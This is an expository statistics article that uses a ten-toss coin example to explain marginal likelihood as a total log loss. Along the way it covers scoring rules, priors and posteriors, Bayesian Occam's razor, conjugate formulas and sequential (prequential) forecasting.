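# Marginal likelihood as a measure of predictive fit: log loss, entropy and KL divergence

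## Probability forecasts, likelihood and log loss

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a statistical model assigns to a whole data set before anyone has seen the data. Bayesian statisticians also call it the model evidence and use it to compare rival models of the same observations. It measures how well a model predicts, because its negative logarithm equals the total penalty the model would receive for forecasting the observations one after another under log loss, a standard scoring rule. Part of that penalty comes from randomness in the source of the data, which no model can remove, and the rest comes from the model's shortcomings.

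All of this rests on a few simpler ideas, and ten tosses of a coin are enough to explain them.

### A model of the coin

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a probability forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. For a coin toss, the forecast is determined by one number, the probability of heads, because the probabilities of heads and tails sum to one.

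A model is a rule that produces such forecasts, usually with one or more adjustable numbers called parameters. In a simple model of a coin, every toss lands heads with probability θ, regardless of the other tosses. The only parameter is θ, the coin's bias, which is 0.5 for a fair coin.

Now suppose the ten tosses come out HHTHHTHHTH, seven heads and three tails. Since the tosses are independent, the model's probability for this exact sequence is a product with ten factors, one θ for each head and one 1 − θ for each tail:

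$$\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$$

The expression equals 1/1024, or about 0.00098, at θ = 0.5 and about 0.0022 at θ = 0.7. When the data are fixed and θ varies, it is called the likelihood. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes "likelihood" and "probability" as the same function under two interpretations.

The likelihood is a function of θ but not a probability distribution over θ, though the two are easy to confuse. For a fixed θ, the probabilities of all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses add up to 1, but for a fixed sequence, the likelihood need not integrate to 1 over θ. Here it never exceeds 0.0023, so the area under its curve between θ = 0 and θ = 1 is also less than 0.0023. *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017) makes the same point with five tosses, one head and then four tails. *Bayesian inference* (2024) attributes the confusion partly to everyday English, where "likelihood"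 and "probability" are synonyms.

Textbooks often calculate the likelihood from the number of heads and ignore the order of the tosses. For example, *Deep Learning for Physicists* considers 17 heads in 20 tosses and finds a peak likelihood of about 0.243 at θ = 17/20. For seven heads in ten tosses, ignoring the order multiplies the expression above by 120, the number of possible orders. This factor doesn't depend on θ, so it doesn't change where the likelihood peaks or the ratio of the likelihoods of any two values of θ. It does change the probability, so scores for ordered and unordered data aren't directly comparable. The figures below all refer to the exact sequence.

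### Prior and posterior

The likelihood alone does not determine how probable it is that θ equals 0.7. That also requires a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter before the data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the distribution over the parameter after updating on the data.

If a factory makes only fair coins and coins with a bias of 0.7, in equal numbers, the prior puts 0.5 on each. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 0.000488 for the fair coin and 0.001112 for the biased one. Their sum, 0.0016, is the marginal likelihood of this two-coin model, and dividing by it gives posterior probabilities of 0.305 for the fair coin and 0.695 for the biased one. Seven heads in ten tosses have only moved the odds on the biased coin from even to a bit better than two to one.

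If nobody knows where the coin came from, a common choice is a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over every θ from 0 to 1. Tirri and Myllymäki (2006) use this prior in *Three Concepts* with the same counts, seven heads in ten flips. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1), one of the beta distributions, which each have two shape parameters. Updating adds the number of heads to the first parameter and the number of tails to the second, which gives Beta(8,4). Its mean is 8/12, or about 0.667, slightly closer to a half than the 0.7 proportion of heads in the data.

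### Log loss

We can compare forecasts by their log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. A lower loss is better. If a forecast gave heads probability q, its loss is −ln q for heads and −ln(1 − q) for tails.

| Probability given to what happened | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.152 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.515 |
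| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 1.737 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.322 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 6.644 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

An outcome to which the forecaster gave probability 0.01 adds as much log loss as nearly 44 outcomes to which they gave 0.9. The infinite penalty in the bottom row looks harsh, and some people consider it a defect. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a Brazil–Ghana match in which one entrant puts 100% on a draw and Brazil wins. He defends the penalty by pointing to a gambler who bets all their money on the wrong result and is then out of the game.

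The two columns of losses differ only in their unit. Shannon (1948) noted in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that the base of the logarithm sets the unit of information. Base 2 gives bits, and a relay with two stable positions stores one bit. Base e gives what he called natural units, now called nats. Converting from nats to bits multiplies every loss by about 1.44.

Log loss uses the logarithm mainly because it turns products into sums. The probability of ten independent tosses is the product of their individual probabilities, so the log loss on the whole sequence is the sum of the losses on each toss. According to MacKay, the log score is the only score that gives the same total whether independent events are scored one at a time or all at once. Working with the sum also avoids numerical underflow. Any given sequence of 1,100 fair tosses has a probability of around 10⁻³³¹, which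 standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, but its log loss is 762 nats.

There is another route to the same formula, which starts from honesty. Say that the cost of a forecast depends only on the probability q it gave to the actual outcome, and write that cost as L(q). If heads has true probability p and the forecaster announces q, the expected cost is

$$p\,L(q) + (1-p)\,L(1-q)$$

A good rule should make the expected loss smallest at q = p, so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Setting the derivative to zero there gives p L′(p) = (1 − p) L′(1 − p). LMU Munich's *Introduction to Machine Learning* takes the natural solution L′(p) = −1/p, which makes both sides equal −1. Integrating gives L(p) = −ln p.

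With two outcomes, other rules also pass the test, the best known being the Brier score, which squares the gaps between the forecast and what happened. With three or more outcomes, the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the probability among the outcomes that did not happen. In MacKay's example, one entrant gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, a draw 30% and a loss 20%, while another gives 55%, 45% and 0. When Brazil wins, the first entrant gets the better Brier score despite having given that result less probability, while the second gets the better log loss. MacKay reports that with more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only possible one that ignores the outcomes that did not occur. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, while Good Judgement Open uses Brier.

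Counting right and wrong calls would be simpler still, but it ignores most of the information in a probability forecast. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a rare disease. Raising a patient's estimated risk from one in a million to one in a thousand does not change the count, because the best yes-or-no guess is "no" both times. Under log loss, if the patient has the disease, the same change reduces the penalty from 13.8 nats to 6.9.

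Many authors, including MacKay, drop the minus sign and call the result a log score, where higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel keep the minus sign, as most recent work does, and remark that "loss" would then be the proper name. For a continuous quantity, such as temperature, the formula uses the probability density instead of the probability. A density can exceed 1, so log loss can be negative for continuous quantities, though not for coin flips.

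In *Rational Decisions*, Good (1952) suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and mentioned a connection with information theory. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) credit him with the logarithmic score.

### Two fixed forecasts

The earlier sequence HHTHHTHHTH has seven heads and three tails. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 every time loses 0.693 nats per toss whatever the outcome, for a total of 6.931 nats, or exactly 10 bits. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.7 every time loses 0.357 nats on each head and 1.204 on each tail, for a total of 2.497 + 3.612 = 6.109 nats. For any fixed forecast, the total log loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood.

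| Fixed forecast for heads | Likelihood | Total log loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000075 | 9.498 |
| 0.5 | 0.000977 | 6.931 |
| 0.6 | 0.001792 | 6.325 |
| 0.7 | 0.002224 | 6.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.001678 | 6.390 |
| 0.9 | 0.000478 | 7.645 |

The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, and any forecast between 0.6 and 0.8 comes within 0.3 nats of the best. One of Gelman's colleagues on Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, complains that log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily but barely separates forecasts in the middle of the range. Ten tosses are too few to tell much about a coin in any case, since a fair one gives seven or more heads about 17% of the time.

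So 0.7 beats the fair coin by 0.823 nats. The comparison is unfair because 0.7 was chosen after seeing seven heads in ten tosses, while anyone could have forecast 0.5 before the first toss. The likelihood always peaks at the observed share of heads, so no other fixed forecast could have done better on these tosses. Choosing the parameter this way (maximum likelihood) is the same as minimising the log loss on data already in hand.

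If a fair coin is tossed ten times and its bias is then fitted to those tosses by maximum likelihood, the fitted value's log loss on them is on average 0.53 nats lower than that of the true value, 0.5, and is never higher. On new tosses, the true value has the lower expected loss. If the coin is fair, a forecaster who keeps using 0.7 has an expected log loss of 7.803 nats over the next ten tosses, compared with 6.931 for one who uses 0.5.

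The problem gets worse with less data. University of Toronto's *Bayesian Parameter Estimation* considers a coin that lands heads on its first two tosses. The best-fitting bias is then 1, which gives any later tail probability zero, although a fair coin lands heads twice in a row a quarter of the time. The ten tosses here also begin with two heads. A forecaster who always used the best fit so far would give heads probability 1 on the third toss, which is a tail, and have an infinite loss with seven tosses left.

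We have not yet scored the model in which the coin has a fixed but unknown bias θ. A model with a known bias, such as 0.5 (a fair coin) or 0.7, gives a definite forecast before the data arrive. When θ is unknown, each possible value gives its own forecast, and picking the best one after seeing the data is cheating for the reasons above.

Harold Jeffreys faced the same difficulty in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* (1935), when he asked whether two populations contain the same proportion of some property. He gave "same" and "different" a prior probability of one half each and put a uniform prior on every unknown proportion. He then integrated over the proportions and compared the two hypotheses by the ratio of their posterior probabilities. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces today's "Bayes factor" back to this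 work. For the coin, the question is how much log loss to assign to a model whose parameter is unknown before the first toss. The Bayesian answer, given in the University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian model choice*, is to average the likelihood over the prior and score the model by the result, its marginal likelihood.

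## Averaging the likelihood over a prior

For a model M with a parameter θ and data D, the average is an integral:

$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid\theta,M)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta$$

The first factor under the integral is the likelihood and the second is the prior density, so values of θ with more prior probability get more weight. Statisticians call this averaging "marginalizing" over θ, which gives the marginal likelihood its name. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the probability of generating the data set from a parameter value drawn at random from the prior.

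We can estimate the marginal likelihood directly from this definition by drawing many biases for the coin from the prior, calculating the probability of HHTHHTHHTH at each bias, and averaging the results. The average approaches the marginal likelihood as the number of draws grows. A slower method avoids calculating the likelihood by simulating ten tosses at each drawn bias and using the fraction of runs that produce that exact sequence as the estimate. In both methods, the observed tosses don't affect which biases are drawn.

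If θ can take only a few values, the integral becomes a weighted sum:

$$p(D\mid M)=\sum_i p(\theta_i\mid M)\,p(D\mid\theta_i,M)$$

The marginal likelihood for the factory that makes two kinds of coin was a sum with two terms. Now suppose there are eleven possible biases, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each with prior probability 1/11. The weighted sum is 0.000689, or one in 1,451. With 101 biases spaced 0.01 apart, it is one in 1,333, and as the spacing shrinks, it approaches one in 1,320.

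### The coin with an unknown bias

We can get the same number exactly. The uniform prior has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so the marginal likelihood is just the area under the likelihood curve. Integrating by parts raises the power of θ by one and lowers the power of 1 − θ by one:

$$\int_0^1\theta^a(1-\theta)^b\,d\theta=\frac{b}{a+1}\int_0^1\theta^{a+1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\,d\theta$$

Doing this three times removes the factor 1 − θ entirely:

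$$\int_0^1\theta^7(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta=\frac38\cdot\frac29\cdot\frac1{10}\int_0^1\theta^{10}\,d\theta=\frac38\cdot\frac29\cdot\frac1{10}\cdot\frac1{11}=\frac1{1320}$$

For h heads and t tails, the same steps give h! t!/(h + t + 1)!, which here is 7! 3!/11!. This is called the beta-binomial calculation because the prior is a beta distribution and the number of heads follows a binomial distribution when θ is fixed.

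| Model | Probability of HHTHHTHHTH | Log loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.7, chosen after the tosses | 1/450 | 6.109 |
| Fair coin | 1/1024 | 6.931 |
| Unknown bias, uniform prior | 1/1320 | 7.185 |

The fair coin's log marginal likelihood is 0.254 nats higher than the unknown-bias model's, even though the tosses came out seven heads to three tails. The Bayes factor, the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, is 1320/1024, or 1.29. If the two models had equal prior probability, the fair coin's posterior probability would be 56%, so these data provide very little evidence either way. With eight heads and two tails, the unknown-bias model would have the higher marginal likelihood, 1/495, about twice that of the fair coin.

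The marginal likelihood of the unknown-bias model is an average of the likelihood over the prior, so it cannot exceed the likelihood at the best-fitting bias, 0.7. The two are equal only if the prior puts all its probability on that value. Here the log marginal likelihood is 1.077 nats lower because the bias was not known in advance.

### A fixed budget of probability

A model's marginal likelihoods for all possible data sets add up to 1. The 1,024 sequences already have a total probability of 1 at each fixed θ, and averaging over θ preserves it:

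$$\sum_D p(D\mid M)=\int\Big(\sum_D p(D\mid\theta,M)\Big)p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta=\int p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta=1$$

So a model can raise the probability of some data sets only by lowering it for others. The table shows how the two coin models divide their probability among the possible data sets.

| Heads in ten tosses | Number of sequences | Each sequence, unknown bias | Share of total, unknown bias | Share of total, fair coin |
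|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 2 | 1/11 | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 1/110 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 1/495 | 18.2% | 8.8% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 1/1320 | 18.2% | 23.4% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 1/2310 | 18.2% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 252 | 1/2772 | 9.1% | 24.6% |

The unknown-bias model allows for a coin that nearly always lands the same way up, so it puts 55% of its probability on the 112 most lopsided sequences, compared with 11% for the fair-coin model. That leaves less for the other 912 sequences, including the one that occurred.

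This averaging is the basis of a well-known argument about Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, argues that nobody needs to add a preference for simplicity by hand, because a complex model can produce many different data sets and so has to spread its probability thinly over them. When the data are compatible with both a simple and a complex model, the simple one usually gives them more probability. The University of Edinburgh course notes illustrate this with two dice, one with ten sides and one with a million. If a program picks one at random, rolls it and reports a 5, the odds favor the ten-sided die by 100,000 to one, because it had a 1 in 10 chance of rolling a 5 and the other had a 1 in a million chance.

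MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people would say the rule is "add 4", but a cubic formula fits the four numbers just as well and predicts −19.9 next. Suppose the "add n" theory allows whole numbers from −50 to 50 for both n and the starting value. Only one of the 101 × 101 combinations gives the sequence, so its marginal likelihood is about 0.0001. The cubic theory has three adjustable fractions as well as a starting value, and with similar ranges its marginal likelihood is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². With no prior preference between the theories, the odds are forty million to one for "add n". MacKay concedes that the size of the odds depends on the ranges, but they favour "add n" either way.

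Lotfi and colleagues give an example from physics. Early in the twentieth century, astronomers tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit with an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law of gravity. Each explanation could have been adjusted to fit many different orbits. General relativity has a much higher marginal likelihood because it could not be adjusted in this way and still predicted the observed orbit. Many later papers take up the argument, including *It's all in your head* (2026), which calls the automatic razor "now well established".

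A model's complexity is not the same as its number of parameters. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, tested MacKay's picture on a small problem. Each data set labelled the nine points of a three-by-three grid plus or minus, so there were 512 possible data sets. One model had no parameters and gave every labelling probability 1/512. The other three were logistic regressions with one, two and three weights, which turn a weighted sum of a point's coordinates into a probability of "plus". For each regression, they drew 100 million settings of the weights from the prior and averaged the likelihoods, as in the recipe above.

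Some of the results matched MacKay's account. When the labels split the grid between two columns, the three-weight model could fit them better than the two-weight model could, yet the two-weight model had the higher marginal likelihood. But the model with no parameters spread its probability most widely, and it did best on irregular labellings that no straight line could separate. Murray and Ghahramani point out that another model without parameters could put probability 1/8 on each of eight chosen labellings and beat all four models on those. They conclude that counting parameters "has no real meaning".

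In the coin example, the fair-coin model has no parameters, yet it spreads its probability evenly over all 1,024 sequences. The unknown-bias model spreads its probability evenly over the eleven possible numbers of heads. Which model looks more spread out depends on whether we describe the data as sequences or as numbers of heads, but the marginal likelihood of the observed sequence doesn't.

### The Occam factor

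MacKay also splits the marginal likelihood into a measure of fit and a penalty. Suppose the posterior has a single narrow peak. The area under the curve of likelihood times prior is then roughly the height of the peak times its width. If the prior is uniform over a range of width σ_θ, and the posterior has width σ_θ|D, this gives

$$p(D\mid M)\approx p(D\mid\hat\theta,M)\times\frac{\sigma_{\theta\mid D}}{\sigma_\theta}$$

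where θ̂ is the best-fitting value. MacKay calls the ratio of widths the Occam factor. It is the fraction of the prior range that is still plausible once the data are in, so a model has a low factor if it needs a finely tuned parameter to fit.

For the coin, a normal curve fitted to the peak at 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.145. A rectangle with the same height and area has width √(2π) × 0.145 = 0.363. The prior has width 1, so the approximate marginal likelihood is 0.002224 × 0.363 = 0.00081. This gives a loss of 7.12 nats, compared with the exact 7.185. The approximation is already close with ten tosses and improves with more data.

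*A Comprehensive Bayesian Discrimination of the Simple Stellar Population Model* (2018), a paper on modelling the light of galaxies, defines the Occam factor exactly, as the average likelihood divided by the maximum likelihood. For the coin that is 0.341, and minus its logarithm is the gap of 1.077 nats. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) interprets the same number as the effective width of the likelihood relative to the width of the prior. MacKay suggests thinking of the prior as a set of distinct submodels, only one of which remains plausible after the data are seen, with the Occam factor as one over their number. Since 1/0.341 is about 2.9, ten tosses can distinguish only about three kinds of coin.

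With several parameters, each contributes its own factor. MacKay gives the example of a picture of a tree with a box sticking out on either side of the trunk, at the same height and in the same colour. There could be one box behind the tree or two. If box heights can take 20 distinguishable values and colours 16, two separate boxes would match in height one time in 20 and in colour one time in 16. Their hidden edges also have to fall behind the trunk or each other, which contributes two more factors of roughly a half each. The product of these four factors is about 1/1,280, which MacKay rounds to odds of 1,000 to one in favour of a single box.

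A parameter that the data don't constrain costs nothing. Suppose the coin has bias θ when someone tosses it right-handed and a separate bias φ when they toss it left-handed, and all ten tosses were right-handed. The likelihood does not contain φ, so φ integrates out:

$$\iint p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta,\varphi)\,d\theta\,d\varphi=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta=\frac1{1320}$$

If the two biases are independent under the prior, the posterior for φ is as wide as its prior, so its Occam factor is 1. *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* gives the same explanation. *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio $r$ and neutrino masses $m_\nu$* (2021) describes this property as known to experts but "widely unappreciated".

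Another model gives the coin one bias for tosses one to five and another for tosses six to ten, each with a uniform prior. The data constrain both parameters. The first half has four heads and one tail and the second has three heads and two tails, so the marginal likelihood is 1/30 × 1/60 = 1/1800. Compared with the single-bias model, the maximum log likelihood is 0.24 nats higher, but the log loss of the marginal likelihood is 0.31 nats worse, at 7.496.

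### A normal mean with known variance

The other standard example is a set of independent measurements x₁, …, xₙ from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance σ², where the prior on μ is normal with mean m and variance τ². *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* (Murphy, 2007) derives the marginal likelihood by expanding all the squares. Grouping the terms around the average reading x̄ gives an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret.

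Start with the likelihood. Write s² for the average squared distance of the readings from x̄. Since the deviations from x̄ sum to zero,

$$\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2=ns^2+n(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

and the likelihood becomes

$$p(D\mid\mu)=(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\,e^{-ns^2/2\sigma^2}\,e^{-n(\bar x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Only the last factor depends on μ. Multiplying by the prior adds a second squared term in μ to the exponent, and completing the square combines the two:

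$$\frac{n(\bar x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{\tau^2}=\frac{(\mu-\mu_n)^2}{\sigma_n^2}+\frac{(\bar x-m)^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

Here μₙ and σₙ² are the mean and variance of the posterior:

$$\frac1{\sigma_n^2}=\frac n{\sigma^2}+\frac1{\tau^2},\qquad \mu_n=\sigma_n^2\left(\frac{n\bar x}{\sigma^2}+\frac m{\tau^2}\right)$$

The integral over μ is now the area under a normal curve without its usual constant, which is √(2π) σₙ. The prior brought in a factor 1/(√(2π) τ), so together they leave σₙ/τ:

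$$p(D)=(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\,e^{-ns^2/2\sigma^2}\times\frac{\sigma_n}{\tau}\times\exp\left(-\frac{(\bar x-m)^2}{2(\tau^2+\sigma^2/n)}\right)$$

With one reading, this reduces to a normal density with mean m and variance σ² + τ², because the reading is the sum of an uncertain mean and independent noise.

The part before the first multiplication sign is the likelihood at the best-fitting mean, μ = x̄. The second factor is the posterior width divided by the prior width, MacKay's Occam factor, which is exact here. The exponential at the end is a penalty for a prior centred far from the data. For four readings, 0, 1, 1 and 2, with σ = 1 and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the log loss at the best fit is 4.68 nats. The narrowing of the standard deviation from 2 to 0.485 adds 1.42, and the off-centre prior adds 0.12, for a total of 6.21.

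As τ grows without limit, σₙ/τ and the marginal likelihood both go to zero, so the marginal likelihood is sensitive to the width of a vague prior. This is also why MacKay insists on proper priors, which integrate to 1, when comparing models.

### Other models with a formula

Both calculations worked because the prior was conjugate to the likelihood, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. For example, a beta prior can give a beta posterior. With a conjugate prior, the marginal likelihood follows from the constants that make the prior and posterior integrate to 1, without a new integral. *Enhancing evidence estimation through informed probability density approximation* (2025) notes that exact formulas exist only for special pairs of this kind. Most other models need approximations.

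The list of exact cases is still useful:

- For outcomes in several categories, the conjugate prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the beta. MacKay sets an exercise about a die that shows its six faces 3, 3, 2, 2, 9 and 11 times in 30 rolls. A uniform prior over all possible biases gives a loss of 52.07 nats and a fair die 53.75, so the data favour a biased die by about 5.4 to one.
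- For normal data with both mean and variance unknown, Murphy gives formulas using a joint prior on the two.
- Linear regression has a formula if the noise and the prior on the weights are both normal.
- Gaussian processes also have one if the noise is normal. These are distributions over functions, in which the function's values at any set of points are jointly normal.

Regression and Gaussian processes share a formula. If C is the covariance matrix that the model assigns to the n observations y before seeing them, noise included, and their prior mean is zero, then the log loss is

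$$\tfrac12\,y^{\top}C^{-1}y+\tfrac12\ln|C|+\tfrac n2\ln 2\pi$$

Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, identifies a data-fit term and a complexity penalty, which are the first two terms here. Another of MacKay's exercises illustrates both terms. Three points, (−8, 8), (−2, 10) and (6, 11), come from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. In one model the line is horizontal, and in the other it can slope. The height at x = 0 and the slope each have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

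| Model | Data fit | Complexity | Constant | Total loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line | 37.375 | 0.693 | 2.757 | 40.825 |
| Line with a slope | 36.776 | 3.001 | 2.757 | 42.534 |

The slope improves the fit by 0.6 nats but adds a complexity penalty of 2.3 nats, so the horizontal line has the higher marginal likelihood. Both marginal likelihoods are still very low, because the prior is centered on heights near 0 and the points lie near 10. Comparing the two values ranks the models but doesn't show that both predict the data poorly.

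### Averaging over the posterior instead

A common mistake is to average the likelihood over the posterior. This is easy to do because software for fitting Bayesian models usually returns a sample of parameter values from the posterior, and averaging their likelihoods takes only one more line of code. *Bayes factors for accelerated life testing models* (2021) describes this estimate, which the statistician Murray Aitkin proposed as the basis of a "posterior Bayes factor", and reports the main criticism of it, that it uses the data twice.

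For the coin, the average of the likelihood over the Beta(8,4) posterior is 0.00162, a loss of 6.424 nats. This is half a nat less than the fair coin's loss, whereas the marginal likelihood favoured the fair coin. The posterior average uses the same tosses twice, first to shift the posterior towards biases that make them more probable and then to test it. It also isn't a probability of the data, because the posterior averages for all 1,024 sequences add up to about 2.97, not 1.

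*The Lindley paradox* (2016) finds that the posterior average even appears to predict better than the true parameter. In a large sample, the true value has an expected loss half a nat per parameter above the best fit, while the posterior average is only about 0.35 nats per parameter above it. No forecast made without seeing the data could beat the true parameter on average.

*Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference* (2010), a critique of Aitkin's book, quotes his reason for the proposal, which is that the ordinary Bayes factor "diverges as the prior becomes diffuse". The complaint is fair, but the posterior average avoids the problem by no longer measuring how well the model predicted the data. Averaging over the posterior is correct for predicting data that were not used to compute the posterior. For example, the Beta(8,4) posterior gives a probability of 2/3 that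 an eleventh toss will be heads.

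## The logarithm of the marginal likelihood as a running total of log loss

The 2/3 chance of heads on an eleventh toss came from a posterior based on the first ten. A forecaster could have worked this way from the start, using the prior to forecast the first toss, updating on the result, forecasting the second toss, and so on. The product of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the ten actual results is the marginal likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so minus the log marginal likelihood is the forecaster's total log loss.

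### The chain rule

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this to one observation after another gives the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid M)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},M)$$

For a Bayesian model, each factor on the right is a predictive distribution, the model's forecast for the next observation averaged over the current distribution of its parameters. To check this, write Zᵢ for the marginal likelihood of the first i observations, with Z₀ = 1. The posterior after i − 1 observations is the prior times their likelihood, divided by Zᵢ₋₁. If the observations are independent once θ is known, the next forecast gives xᵢ the probability

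$$\int p(x_i\mid\theta)\,\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{Z_{i-1}}\,d\theta=\frac{Z_i}{Z_{i-1}}$$

When we multiply these ratios together, every Z cancels except the last, which is the marginal likelihood of all the data.

With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the posterior after h heads and t tails is Beta(h + 1, t + 1), so the forecast probability of heads is the posterior mean, (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* interprets it as the observed share of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. The table applies the rule to the ten tosses, with losses in nats.

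| Toss | Result | Probability given to the result | Log loss | Running total | Running total, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | H | 2/3 | 0.405 | 1.099 | 1.386 |
| 3 | T | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2.485 | 2.079 |
| 4 | H | 3/5 | 0.511 | 2.996 | 2.773 |
| 5 | H | 4/6 | 0.405 | 3.401 | 3.466 |
| 6 | T | 2/7 | 1.253 | 4.654 | 4.159 |
| 7 | H | 5/8 | 0.470 | 5.124 | 4.852 |
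| 8 | H | 6/9 | 0.405 | 5.529 | 5.545 |
| 9 | T | 3/10 | 1.204 | 6.733 | 6.238 |
| 10 | H | 7/11 | 0.452 | 7.185 | 6.931 |

The heads contribute the numerators 1 to 7, the tails contribute 1 to 3, and the denominators run from 2 to 11. The product is therefore 7! 3!/11! = 1/1320, the number we found earlier by integration. The unknown-bias model is ahead of the fair coin after tosses 2, 5 and 8, each time following a pair of heads, and falls behind again when the next toss is a tail.

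Without the imaginary tosses, the forecast is the best fit to the tosses so far, which has an infinite loss on the third toss. Adding half a head and half a tail instead of one of each also avoids the infinite loss. This corresponds to the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, known as Jeffreys' prior. Its total loss on these tosses is 7.514 nats, 0.33 more than that of Laplace's rule, because Jeffreys' prior puts more weight on very lopsided coins.

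Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, made this kind of step-by-step forecasting the basis of a general approach to statistics, which he called "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". His slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, describe the basic idea as using past predictive performance to assess future performance. One of his rules is "no peeping", meaning that each forecast must come before the outcome. Another is that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts made for the observed sequence, not on what the system would have forecast for other sequences. The marginal likelihood satisfies both. It averages the likelihood over every parameter value, including some that fit badly, but we can compute it from the ten probabilities in the third column without knowing the model.

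The chain rule also works in reverse. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) explains that any strategy for forecasting the next outcome from the earlier ones defines a probability distribution over whole sequences. The minus log probability of a sequence under that distribution is the strategy's total log loss on it. The strategy doesn't need a prior or parameters. For example, suppose a rule gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each on the first two tosses, and after that gives tails 0.9 following two heads in a row and heads 0.9 otherwise. This rule predicts every one of the last eight tosses correctly, so its total loss is only 2.229 nats. We wrote the rule after seeing the tosses, but it is still a valid probability model, and we could test it on the next ten.

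### Maximising one and minimising the other

Suppose several models have each forecast the same n observations. Choosing the one with the highest marginal likelihood is then the same as choosing the one with the lowest average log loss:

1. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the model with the highest marginal likelihood also has the highest log marginal likelihood.
2. Changing the sign reverses the order, so that model has the lowest value of minus the log marginal likelihood.
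3. By the chain rule, this value is the model's total log loss over its successive forecasts.
4. Dividing every total by the same n leaves the order unchanged, so the model also has the lowest average log loss.

In symbols,

$$\arg\max_M\,p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid M)=\arg\min_M\,-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},M)$$

The fair-coin model has a higher marginal likelihood than the unknown-bias model (1/1024 versus 1/1320), so its average log loss is lower (0.693 versus 0.719 nats per toss). *Models and Selection Criteria for Regression and Classification* (2013) describes the model with the highest log marginal likelihood as the best sequential predictor of the data under a logarithmic utility.

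Total and average log loss rank models the same way on the same data, but averaging hides the difference between the totals, which is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. A gap of 0.0254 nats per toss gives a Bayes factor of only 1.29 after ten tosses, but about 10¹¹⁰ after 10,000.

The models also have to forecast the same data, because a lower average loss on a more predictable data set does not show that a model is better. This is easy to overlook when a model describes inputs as well as outputs. If a spam model assigns probabilities to both the words of each email and its label, "spam" or "not spam", its marginal likelihood includes the loss from predicting the words, which may be far larger than the loss from predicting the labels. For this situation, *Models and Selection Criteria* proposes summing only the log probabilities of the labels, each given its own email and the earlier emails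 and labels. The model with the highest sum can differ from the one with the highest marginal likelihood.

The equivalence also doesn't cover the log loss at a single fitted parameter value, which people often mean when they say that training a model minimises log loss. For the coin, the best-fitting bias has a lower log loss than the fair coin, but the unknown-bias model has a higher one, so the two methods rank the models differently. *A tutorial introduction* calls the sequential forecasts "honest" because each one uses only earlier data. The loss on fresh data after fitting is a third quantity, and the choice between it and the marginal likelihood comes up later.

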